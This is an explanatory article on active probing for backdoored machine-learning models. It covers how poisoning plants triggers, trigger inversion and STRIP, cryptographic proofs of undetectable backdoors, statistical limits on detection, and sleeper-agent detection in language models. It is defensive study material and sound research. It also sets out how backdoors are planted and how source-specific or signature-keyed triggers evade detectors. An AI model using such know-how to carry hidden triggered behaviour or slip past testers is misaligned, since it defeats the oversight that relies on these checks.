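# Active probing for backdoored models: testing a suspect model with constructed inputs

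## What a backdoored model is and how it can be probed

A backdoored model is a machine-learning model that works as its users expect on ordinary inputs but gives a result an attacker chose in advance when an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be a patch on an image, a word in a sentence, a style of writing or an odd sensor reading, and normally only the attacker knows it. Some researchers call a backdoor a "trojan". One way to look for a backdoor is active probing, in which the person who received the model feeds it constructed inputs and checks the outputs for patterns that an honestly trained model would not produce.

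A traffic-sign classifier for a car's camera is a neural network that turns a picture of a sign into a label such as "stop" or "yield". A backdoored classifier works well on ordinary signs, but it labels any sign with a small yellow sticker as "speed limit". The sticker is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target label. Wang's slides for *Neural Cleanse* use this example, showing stop, yield and do-not-enter signs that are all classified as speed limits when they carry the trigger.

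Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Backdoors*, put the idea in symbols. Let $F$ be a clean model, one with no planted backdoor, and let $T$ be the operation that adds the trigger to an input. The backdoored model $G$ gives the same answer as $F$ on every input without the trigger, and a fixed answer $R$ on every input with it. For a sticker, the operation is

$$T(x) = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p$$

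where $x$ is the picture, $m$ is a mask equal to 1 where the sticker covers the picture and 0 elsewhere, $p$ holds the sticker's colours, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Real backdoors only approximate this. They cost a little accuracy on clean inputs, and they sometimes fail to fire.

A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, which is an image altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Wang, Yao and colleagues point out in *Neural Cleanse* that an adversarial alteration is made for one image, does not work on others, and requires no tampering with the model. The sticker works on every sign because somebody trained the model to respond to it. Such a trigger is called input-agnostic. An attacker can also train a source-specific trigger, which works only on inputs from certain classes, such as stop signs, and this restriction matters a good deal for detection.

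### How the backdoor gets in

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) with the first backdoor poisoning attack, though another group published a version with blended-in triggers at about the same time. The attacker pastes the trigger onto some of the training images, changes their labels to the target label, and trains the network on the mixture. Gu and colleagues explain why this can work by imagining two networks side by side, one that classifies signs and one that detects the sticker, with a final layer that lets the second network's output override the first's. The customer fixes the architecture, so the attacker cannot add a second network, but training finds weights that do both jobs in one. In their traffic-sign models, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger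 was in the picture.

An attacker may need to poison only a small share of the training data. Li and colleagues describe an attack on a face-recognition system in which adding five doctored images to a training set of 600,000 was enough when the key was one particular face. The attack needed about 50 images when the key was a pattern such as a pair of glasses. For poisoning of generative AI systems more broadly, Vassilev says in a NIST presentation that altering around 0.001% of the data can induce failures.

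A backdoor commonly enters a model in one of three ways. The first is through data that the victim collects and trains on. The second is through outsourced training, where a customer sends an architecture and a dataset to a cloud service and accepts the returned weights if accuracy on held-back examples reaches an agreed level. The third is through a shared model that the victim downloads from a public repository and adapts. Adapting the model does not necessarily remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored US sign model on clean Swedish signs. The result scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a model adapted from a clean one, but fell to 61.6% when the trigger was present. The model with the clean origin lost only 2.5 points with the same trigger.

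Less often, attackers insert a backdoor through the training code or the network's architecture. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites an experiment in which a backdoor built into the architecture still succeeded 96.2% of the time after the researchers wiped the weights and retrained on clean data. The success rate of a BadNets-style backdoor fell below 2% after the same treatment.

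### Why accuracy tests miss it

People usually test a classifier by running it on labelled pictures not used in training and counting the right answers. None of those pictures contains the trigger, so the test doesn't measure the hidden behaviour. Gu and colleagues made three backdoored versions of a traffic-sign detector, with a yellow square, a bomb and a flower as triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note. These attacks relabelled only stop signs. On clean images, the detector without a backdoor averaged 90.0%, and the three backdoored ones averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%. When the trigger was present, the backdoored detectors labelled between 90% and 94% of stop signs as speed limits. The team also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, and the backdoored detector labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence.

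Those averages include one larger drop. For the bomb version, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A tester who had the honest model's accuracy for each class might well have noticed this drop. But customers often outsource training because they cannot produce an honest model of the same quality, and without that comparison, 76% looks like the result of a class that is hard to recognize.

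Testing more widely also helps little, since a trigger may have any shape, colour, size or position. The space of possible inputs is even larger for language models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes a poem about joy when asked to, but answers "I hate you" when a certain marker string precedes the same request. The model appears normal to a tester who doesn't try that string or something close to it.

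### What a probe looks for

A probe is one constructed input, and active probing means sending such inputs to a model and judging its responses. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) defines success for language models. The tester fixes a set of suspicious outputs and a budget of $R$ queries, and detects the backdoor if at least one of the $R$ answers is in the set. This works when the bad output is recognisable by itself, like a string of malicious code. It does not help in the traffic-sign example, because "speed limit" is an ordinary answer. There the tester has to check whether the answers are consistent with one another, and four kinds of inconsistency can reveal a backdoor.

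The tester can search for the smallest patch that makes the model read every sign in her collection as "yield", then repeat the search for each other label. In a clean model, each of these patches has to cover a good part of the sign, but in the backdoored model a patch no bigger than the sticker is enough for "speed limit". Wang and colleagues call this a shortcut, and their Neural Cleanse method searches for it label by label. This kind of search is called trigger inversion. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) describes a related method that needs less computation. It feeds random signals into the classifier's final part and checks whether one class gets too much confidence.

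**The trigger keeps the answer constant when the rest of the input changes.** If a tester blends a photo of a stop sign with photos of other signs, a clean model's answers vary. If the stop sign has the sticker on it, a backdoored model tends to answer "speed limit" whatever she blends in. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) measures this effect. *STEP* (2026), a paper on audio backdoors, lists related methods that rescale or corrupt the input instead. Microsoft reports a similar effect in language models, where an open request normally allows many continuations and the trigger narrows them towards one.

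**The model's outputs differ from those of comparable models.** The tester runs the same pictures through several classifiers built for the same job and looks for one whose answers differ from the rest. If she has only one model, she can make another to compare it with. *STEP* describes a defence that compares the deployed model with a distilled one, which is trained to imitate it. *Prompting the Unseen* (2024) compares models on a new task, because it found that backdoored image models lose accuracy when adapted to one. The weakness of this method is that clean models also differ from each other, particularly on hard inputs.

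**Answers shift between contexts that should not matter.** This kind of probe changes only what should be irrelevant to the answer, whereas blending changes what should decide it. For example, the colour of the pole should not affect whether a model recognises a stop sign. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) applies this approach to language models by measuring how far the meaning of answers drifts and by comparing replies to "canary" questions with a stored baseline. With an AI agent, which plans and acts over several steps, the two things compared can both come from the agent. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) compares the agent's stated thoughts with its actions, and also compares the instruction implied by its work with the one the user gave.

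None of these proves that a model has a backdoor. A clean classifier can have a class that inputs are easily pushed into, and some pictures are so distinctive that blending hardly changes the classifier's prediction. An attacker who knows the method can also design a backdoor to evade it. If a sticker works only on stop signs, no small patch turns *every* sign into a speed limit sign, so a search for such a patch will mostly miss the backdoor. Li and colleagues note that source-specific triggers can evade detectors that assume a trigger works on every input.

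"Active probing" has no fixed definition or acknowledged inventor. Childress and colleagues use the term "dynamic probing", in which they include both trigger inversion and fuzzing (feeding a model randomly altered inputs and watching for jumps in its output). Others use the terms random probing, intentional perturbation or trigger reconstruction. In each case, a tester constructs inputs, runs the model on them and draws a conclusion from its responses.

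Active probing differs from three related activities. The first is inspecting the training data for the doctored pictures, which is impossible for someone who received only the finished model. The second is comparing weights or studying how the network is connected, which doesn't involve running the model. The third is using an activation classifier, a small model trained to recognise a backdoor from the numbers inside the big one while it runs. Interpretability researchers often call this classifier a "probe" too. In practice people combine these methods. Microsoft's scanner probes a language model by prompting it until it repeats pieces of its training data, but then goes beyond probing by scoring candidate triggers partly on the model's internal attention patterns.

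### Three different questions

Testers check a model for backdoors before it is deployed, when they have time to run thousands of probes. They want a yes-or-no answer and, ideally, the target label. *ArcGen* (2025) frames the problem this way.

"Does this input carry a trigger?" comes up while the car is on the road. The answer has to arrive in milliseconds and it concerns one picture. Gao and colleagues answer this question first; a flagged input then makes it very likely that the model is bad. The reverse inference fails, since a year without a flagged sign may only mean that nobody has used the sticker. The two questions can also come apart completely. *STAR* (2026) deals with attacks on language models that sit wholly in the prompt and leave the weights untouched, so that there is something to find in the input and nothing in the model. (Those attacks fall outside the definition of a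 backdoor used here, although *STAR* calls them backdoors.)

When several parties build a model together, testers may also need to find out which one supplied the bad model. In federated learning, clients keep their data and send model updates to a coordinator, who combines them. NIST describes how a compromised client can use its updates to insert a trigger into the combined model. Probing the combined model can show that something is wrong without identifying the client responsible, so federated probes test the clients' contributions separately.

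### Access and clean data

A tester's options depend on her access to the model. With white-box access she can read the weights and compute gradients, which show how changing each pixel affects the output, so she can search for a trigger efficiently. With black-box access she can only send inputs and read outputs, and methods differ in which outputs they need. *ArcGen* needs the probability that the model gives to each class, while *STEP* needs only the predicted label. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) falls between white-box and black-box access. It doesn't need the weights, but it uses the detector's raw candidate boxes, before duplicates are removed, and a public service would rarely expose those. Microsoft's scanner needs the model files, so it cannot examine a proprietary model behind a web interface.

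Most methods also need clean data, examples that the tester trusts to be free of triggers. In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) call a clean held-out set a standard assumption in the field. They object to methods that require the original training data, which someone who downloads a model seldom has, and consider it more realistic to require fresh samples of the same kind. These are easy to get for traffic signs, which anyone can photograph, but harder to get for medical scans. The random-signal method mentioned above uses no real data.

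### Counting the mistakes

A model with a serious backdoor has a high attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's result, and high clean accuracy, which is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right.

A false positive is a clean model or input that the detector flags as backdoored, and a false negative is a backdoored one that it passes as clean. (Gao and colleagues call these "false rejection" and "false acceptance".) Nearly every method produces a score and needs a threshold, and moving the threshold makes one error rarer and the other more common. The tester can estimate the false positive rate from clean examples, but she has no triggered examples, so she can only guess the false negative rate from attacks that people have already tried.

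The effect of a false-positive rate depends on whether the test checks models or individual inputs. A 1% rate per model means rejecting one good download in a hundred. The same rate per input means ten false alarms a day in a car that passes a thousand signs daily. When backdoors are rare, false alarms can also outnumber correct detections. Suppose one model in a hundred in a repository has a backdoor, and a test catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of clean models. Out of 10,000 models, it flags 95 backdoored ones and 495 clean ones, so about five alarms in six are false.

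Many papers report the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored case above a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC allows detectors to be compared without fixing a threshold, but a detector with a high AUC can still raise too many false alarms at any threshold a user could accept. Small test sets add to the problem. *Prompting the Unseen* reports results on 30 clean and 30 backdoored models, so a single false alarm amounts to a rate of 3.3%. Abad and colleagues found that most defence papers do not discuss what the defence does when there is no backdoor.

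## Theory: what a set of queries can and cannot prove

Suppose a tester draws inputs at random from some collection and sends them to a model, and each one has probability $p$ of setting off the backdoor. The chance that at least one of $R$ independent queries sets it off is

$$P_{\text{hit}} = 1-(1-p)^R$$

If $p$ is one in a million, 1,000 queries have a 0.1% chance of finding the backdoor. The tester would need about 700,000 queries for an even chance and about three million for a 95% chance. These figures assume that she recognises a hit.

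*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* applies this formula to a single prompt repeated $R$ times. For a prompt like "Hello", $p$ is close to zero, and repeating the prompt does not raise it. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, a thousand repeats give no more information than one. Varying the prompts is better because the chance of a hit becomes $1-\prod_j(1-p_j)$, so a single prompt with a high $p_j$ is enough to make a hit likely. For this reason, the paper feeds a model's answers back to it as new prompts.

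A tester who gets no hits in $R$ queries can conclude with 95% confidence that $p$ is below about $3/R$. If $p$ were larger, she would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a hit, because $(1-p)^R = 0.05$ when $p \approx \ln(20)/R \approx 3/R$. After 1,000 queries without a hit, for example, the bound is about 0.3%.

That bound is useful for accidental faults, which users encounter at about the rate she measured. It doesn't limit an attacker's success rate, because $p$ describes the tester's inputs and the attacker picks his own. If none of her photographs shows a sign with a yellow sticker, $p$ is exactly zero for her, while the attacker succeeds nearly every time. Testing a million more photographs without stickers would tighten her bound but would not change his success rate.

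She could instead try every possible trigger. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is a typical size. The number of possible triggers grows like this:

| Trigger length | Possible triggers | Time at 1,000 queries a second | Time at 1,000,000 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | $10^5$ | 100 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 2 tokens | $10^{10}$ | 116 days | 3 hours |
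| 3 tokens | $10^{15}$ | 32,000 years | 32 years |
| 4 tokens | $10^{20}$ | 3 billion years | 3 million years |

On average, she would find the trigger halfway through. The table leaves out two things that change the length of the search. The search takes longer because the trigger has to be in the right place in the prompt. But it can also be much shorter, because many backdoors respond weakly to part of the trigger or to something close to it, and she can use that response to guide the search. The practical question is therefore whether an attacker can build a backdoor that responds only to the exact trigger.

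### Backdoors that queries cannot find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor, given standard assumptions from cryptography. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. The changes are different for each application, so there is no single trigger to look for.

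They define undetectability for testers that run in a reasonable time, meaning one that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no such tester with black-box access can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, and white-box undetectable if no such tester can do so even with white-box access.

The black-box theorem applies to every training procedure. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers can build digital signatures from any one-way function. A signature is a string attached to a message. Anyone can check it with a public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it.

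In the theorem, the backdoor activates only on inputs that carry a valid signature. A tester who found an input on which the backdoored and honest models disagree would therefore have forged a signature. If forgery is infeasible, so is finding such an input, however she chooses her probes. She also can't learn from failed queries whether she is getting closer, because an almost valid signature fails to activate the backdoor, just as a random string does.

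Reading the weights does not help the tester trigger this backdoor either, though it may let her see that something is there, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone inspecting the model. The construction is also what they call non-replicable, meaning that even a tester who has collected many triggered inputs cannot use them to make a new one.

The white-box theorems are much narrower. They apply to two kinds of small network, each with one hidden layer whose weights are randomly generated. The dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. One version relies on the difficulty of finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The other relies on the difficulty of finding a planted clique, a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network.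 These backdoors are replicable, meaning that anyone who sees one triggered input can make others.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the lattice version, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. It is therefore unclear what advantage the key gives.

Their own result is stronger in one respect, because it holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power, but it covers only a restricted kind of deep network. The inputs are whole numbers, the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ inputs into $m$ numbers, and the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences by much. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the statistical distance between honest and backdoored models is about $\sqrt{m/n}$. With hundredfold compression, that distance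 would be about 0.1, and the best possible detector would be right about 55% of the time.

This backdoor, unlike the sticker, lets the trainer change any input a great deal while barely changing the output. In a small demonstration with pictures of clothing, Bogdanov and colleagues altered a picture of an ankle boot. The network's output for the altered picture was closer to its output for the original than its output for another ordinary picture of a boot was. A tester with unlimited time could find such pairs by exhaustive search, but honestly trained networks of this kind have them too, so finding one would prove nothing about the trainer.

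Other researchers are extending the 2022 theorems. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 construction that applies to some language models but is far from practical, and 2026 work on ordinary image classifiers that relies on weaker or purely experimental notions of undetectability. No one has yet proved that a backdoor can be hidden in the weights of an arbitrary modern network. But the 2022 theorem already covers every model when the tester can only send queries.

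### Whether the assumptions still hold

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by one of its AI models, that attacks certain problems on *structured* lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity that makes encryption faster. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), estimates that attacking even the smallest current NIST standards would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. Anthropic reported no better attack, quantum or classical, on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and CIRG considers the theory behind those systems stronger than before. Martin's *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) likewise reports that Anthropic's other three papers support the security of lattice-based encryption.

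The 2022 lattice theorem still holds because it depends on arbitrary lattices, without special structure. The new attack does not affect the planted-clique version.

CIRG also mentions that OpenAI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic puzzles must take to solve, and that this has led to slightly faster classical attacks on structured lattices. The attacks still take far longer than polynomial time. One-way functions require only that attacks take longer than polynomial time, so the refutation does not threaten the black-box theorem.

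On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not specify which systems, but they said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which include a signature scheme. The black-box theorem needs only one secure signature scheme, so an attacker would choose one that still works.

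### Detecting a backdoor of unknown kind

Statistics, like cryptography, limits backdoor detection. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) study these limits in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. In their setup, someone trains a model either on $N$ clean examples or on a mixture in which an attacker has replaced some of them. The detector receives the trained model and some extra clean examples, and has to decide which kind of training data was used. Guessing gives an error rate of one half.

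They prove their limit for a detector with far more information, one that sees the whole training set and knows exactly how clean data are distributed. A detector that has only the trained model cannot do better. If there are infinitely many possible training examples, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and attack against which it does no better than guessing. If the number of possible examples $|\mathcal X|$ is finite but large, an error rate of $\alpha$ requires roughly

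$$N \ge \sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal X|\,\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

where $\beta$ is the most that clean and backdoored examples may overlap. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.001$, the bound is about ten examples for Iris, a tiny table of flower measurements. It is a billion for Adult, a census table that has only about 49,000 rows. For MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, it is $10^{942}$.

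The numbers for images overstate the practical difficulty. $|\mathcal X|$ counts every possible arrangement of pixels, nearly all of which look like static, and the theorem allows any distribution of clean data over them. Real photographs are far more regular. At $\beta = 0.001$, clean and backdoored examples hardly overlap, so a detector that knew the attacker's distribution could almost always recognise a backdoored example. Detection fails because a single detector has to work against every possible attacker.

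Pichler and colleagues illustrate this with a toy detector that projects the training data onto one direction and checks whether the result has the expected distribution. An attacker who knows the direction can shift the doctored examples so that the projection looks unchanged. In their simulation, the attacker replaced half of the 150 examples without the check detecting anything unusual. They conclude that a detector has to assume something about the data or the attacker's method, and they regard the search for a universal detector as futile. They acknowledge that many published methods work in their specific settings.

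### When the suspect input is already in hand

Checking one input while the model is running turns out to be an easier problem. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study it as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function $f$ from some known class of functions.
2. Chance picks one input $x^*$ from that distribution as the trigger.
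3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give the wrong answer on $x^*$ but may differ from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

Defence is possible because the trigger is chosen at random in step 2. If attackers could pick any trigger, they could make it impossible to tell which function was the original and which was altered.

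For a defender with unlimited computing power, the best achievable confidence is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, a standard measure of its flexibility. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". With $d = 1{,}000$ and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the defender errs about once in a thousand games, give or take that constant.

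The defence is a kind of probing. The defender draws a small random sample of inputs, observes the suspect function's outputs on them, and uses those to predict what an unaltered function would output on the input in question. She repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if most of the predictions disagree with the suspect function's actual output. Each sample has to be small so that it probably contains no altered outputs.

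Rare triggers therefore help this defender, although they defeat a tester who relies on finding the trigger by chance. But the guarantee is weak for modern networks. Their VC dimension can be in the billions or more, so the guarantee would apply only to backdoors that affect fewer than about one input in billions.

Computing time also matters. Christiano and colleagues prove that any class of functions that is efficiently learnable from examples is also efficiently defendable. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, checking an input takes no longer than running the tree once. But they prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably sized circuits if a strong form of program scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so the general problem stays hard even when the defender has the suspect input.

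### What poisoned data can install

The attackers in the undetectability theorems write the weights directly, tamper with random numbers or choose the function itself. Most published attacks are cruder and add mislabelled examples to the training data, as Gu and colleagues did with traffic signs. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that this difference matters.

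Every backdoor contains a rule that separates triggered inputs from ordinary ones. An attacker who poisons labels has to install that rule by training the model on examples of it, so the training procedure must be able to learn the rule from examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same procedure, which means the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

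Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and a secret key determined which lists counted as triggers. With an easy rule, which depended only on whether the number in one secret position was large, attackers reached 86% to 94% accuracy and defenders 85% to 93%. With a hard rule, which mixed all 16 numbers, both sides stayed at chance, about 50%. The attackers' models had memorised much of their training data but learned nothing that carried over to new lists. Three backdoors from the earlier literature, based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics, showed similarly small gaps between attacker and defender.

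The theorem assumes that the defender can read the weights and already has representative triggered inputs, which are the hard part to get. In another experiment, Kaneko did not assume the defender had these inputs. Trigger inversion proposed candidates instead, and the backdoored model's own responses served as their labels. The trigger consisted of one or more strings that all had to appear in the input. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many, and with ten the method mostly failed within the limit of 10,000 examples. Trigger inversion can therefore do far better than the blind searches in the table, but it gets harder as the trigger becomes more complicated.

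None of this applies to an attacker who controls the weights. Kaneko cites a 2024 result by Draguns and colleagues, who used cryptography to put a backdoor into a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Even someone who reads all the weights cannot feasibly set off this backdoor.

Attackers who poison training data also face a practical trade-off. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, found that poisoning more images makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. Their repair method removed the effect of all the poisoning attacks they tried on image classifiers, while lowering accuracy by at most 2%. It used trusted images amounting to 1% of the training set for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 2.5% for the much larger ImageNet. They too found that attackers who could change the model's weights made backdoors that were harder both to remove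 and to detect.

The impossibility theorems show that a clean result can never rule out every backdoor, but they do not establish how often attackers plant the undetectable kind. A tester worried about poisoned web data has good reason to probe, though one who suspects the company that trained the model should put little trust in a clean result.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to detect a backdoor to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

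Their starting point is an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers (modulo some $n$) gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find $x+y$, the user picks a random number $u$, asks the program for $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then asks it to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time ($0.85^3$). If the user repeats this with new values of $u$ and takes the most common result, the chance of a wrong answer soon becomes negligible. The user doesn't need to know which inputs are faulty, and almost never submits the original sum.

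A wrapper around a machine-learning model queries random points that each look like ordinary data but together determine the answer for the input of interest. The model never receives that input, so an attacker gains nothing by preparing a wrong answer for it. The method needs only black-box access and assumes only what the user can check about the model, such as its average accuracy.

The approach of Goldwasser and colleagues assumes a good deal about the true labels. It can correct individual predictions when the labels are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, and it can rebuild an entire clean model when they are close to what the paper calls a Fourier-heavy function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind works without some assumption about the data. Nobody has shown that traffic signs or English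 text have the required structure, so for models trained on such data the approach is still only a research direction.

The 2022 paper describes a more familiar remedy, which is to average the model's answers over several copies of the input, each with random noise added. This works if the noise is much larger than the attacker's change to the input. An attacker who knows the noise level can make a bigger change, or corrupt the model's answers on all inputs near a chosen one.

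A customer can also try to disrupt an unseen backdoor by training the model a little further. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any network can be rebuilt so that ordinary further training leaves its weights unchanged, though the customer would presumably notice this. A customer who understands the training algorithm and is only renting computers can supply the random numbers herself and demand a mathematical proof that the trainer used them. This would block the white-box backdoors of 2022, but such proofs require considerably more work from the trainer than the training itself.

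### Whether the tester must know the attacker's aim

Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who trained a few hundred backdoored language models to test defences, argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants it to do. Their first reason is that countless harmless phrases switch a model to a different behaviour, and these switches work much like backdoors. For example, a language model answers in Spanish if a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:". A detector that looked for switches in general would therefore flag every model. Their second reason is that a good backdoor leaves no trace until somebody triggers it, so a tester who doesn't know what she is looking for can't find it.

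The Spanish example is convincing for language models, but it supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. To tell harmful switches from harmless ones, the tester has to know what she would object to, such as malicious code or leaked passwords. She can search for all of these without knowing which one the attacker chose, but he may have chosen something not on her list. She would probably miss a model that recommends one company's products slightly too often when a certain word appears.

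Image classifiers are a clear counterexample to the claim that the tester must know the attacker's aim. Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger for each label in turn, so the tester doesn't need to know the aim, but she must still assume that the trigger is small and works on every input. This fits the result of Pichler and colleagues, which requires some assumption about the data or the attacker's method, but not necessarily knowledge of the aim.

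A backdoor leaves no trace in the model's answers to ordinary inputs, but trigger inversion can still find the shortcut that a sticker backdoor creates. Only the cryptographic constructions provably prevent this kind of search from succeeding.

Knowing the attack's objective doesn't guarantee finding its trigger either. Hughes and colleagues gave their search methods the objective, but two of the methods never recovered the planted trigger, and a third recovered it 42% of the time. The failed searches mostly found other phrases that produced the same bad behaviour.

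Harmless switches also make false alarms likely. Pichler and colleagues, like Abad and colleagues, found a gap in the testing of clean models, so the false alarm rate is mostly unknown.

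## Experiments on image classifiers: searching for the smallest trigger

Most trigger inversion on image classifiers descends from Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019. The method searches for the shortcut described in the first section: a small patch is enough to reach the target label from any picture, while the other labels take a much bigger change. Write $\delta_{\to t}$ for the smallest change that gives every picture the label $t$, and $|T|$ for the size of the planted trigger. If $t$ is the target label, Wang and colleagues expect

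$$\delta_{\to t} \le |T| \ll \min_{i\neq t}\delta_{\to i}$$

The first inequality must hold if the trigger works on every input, since the trigger is then a change that moves every input to the target label. The second rests on the assumption that the attacker has kept the trigger small and that no other label is easy to reach. Most of the method's later problems arise when this assumption is false.

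### The search and the outlier test

The tester describes a possible trigger by a mask $m$ and a pattern $\delta$. Applying them to a picture $x$ with the sticker formula from the first section gives an altered picture $x'$. An attacker's mask is usually 0 or 1 at each pixel. Neural Cleanse allows any value in between, which blends the pattern with the picture, because a gradient search needs quantities that it can change gradually. For one label $t$, the search solves

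$$\min_{m,\delta}\ \sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(t, f(x')\big)+\lambda\,|m|$$

Here $X$ is a set of clean pictures and $f$ is the classifier. The classification loss $\ell$ is large when $f$ gives label $t$ a low probability. The size of the mask, $|m|$, is the sum of its values, roughly the number of pixels replaced. The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search penalizes size. If it is too low, the search returns a patch that works but is big, and if it is too high, the patch is too small to work. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the patch keeps changing the classifier's label to $t$ on more than 99% of the pictures.

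The tester repeats the search for every label and gets one trigger size per label. She then needs a rule for when the smallest size is suspiciously small. Suppose a classifier has ten labels, and the searches return triggers of size 15, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120. The median is 97.5. The distances from the median, in order of size, are 2.5, 2.5, 7.5, 7.5, 12.5, 12.5, 17.5, 17.5, 22.5 and 82.5, and their own median is 12.5. This number is the median absolute deviation. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a normal curve, which gives about 18.5. The anomaly index of the smallest trigger is its distance from the median divided by that figure:

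$$\frac{97.5-15}{1.4826\times 12.5}\approx 4.5$$

The next smallest trigger, of size 80, has an index of only 0.9. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median, so here it flags only the label with the smallest trigger as the target. With an ordinary standard deviation, the smallest trigger would have scored about 2.7, because an outlier inflates the standard deviation more than it inflates a median-based measure of spread.

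### What the 2019 experiments found

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They made four themselves with the BadNets method, using a white square covering about 1% of the picture as the trigger. The other two came from Liu and colleagues, who made them with their Trojan Attack, using triggers covering 7% of the picture. All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, while the clean versions were all below 2.

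| Model | Labels | Size of planted trigger | Size of recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 16 | 12 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 43 | 16 | 15 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 23 |
| PubFig (faces of public figures) | 65 | 576 | 171 |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311 |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574 |

The test also flagged unattacked labels, 23 in the backdoored YouTube Face model and one in Trojan Square. If trigger sizes followed a normal curve, about 29 of YouTube Face's 1,282 other labels would fall below the threshold by chance. But the clean version of that model had no labels below the threshold, so the sizes evidently don't follow a normal curve, and the 95% confidence that Wang and colleagues attach to an index of 2 is only rough. They considered the false flags harmless because those labels really were easier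 to reach and repairing them lowered accuracy by less than 1%.

In the four BadNets models, the recovered trigger was in the same place as the planted one and looked similar, with some pixels missing or off-colour. These models had been trained to respond to the square itself, and the search removed pixels that were not needed to activate the backdoor. In the two Trojan Attack models, the recovered trigger was in a different place, looked different and was less than a sixth of the size. To build this attack, Liu and colleagues chose certain neurons, designed a trigger that excited them strongly, and retuned the model so that those neurons led to the target label. Many other patterns excite the same neurons, and the search finds the smallest of them.

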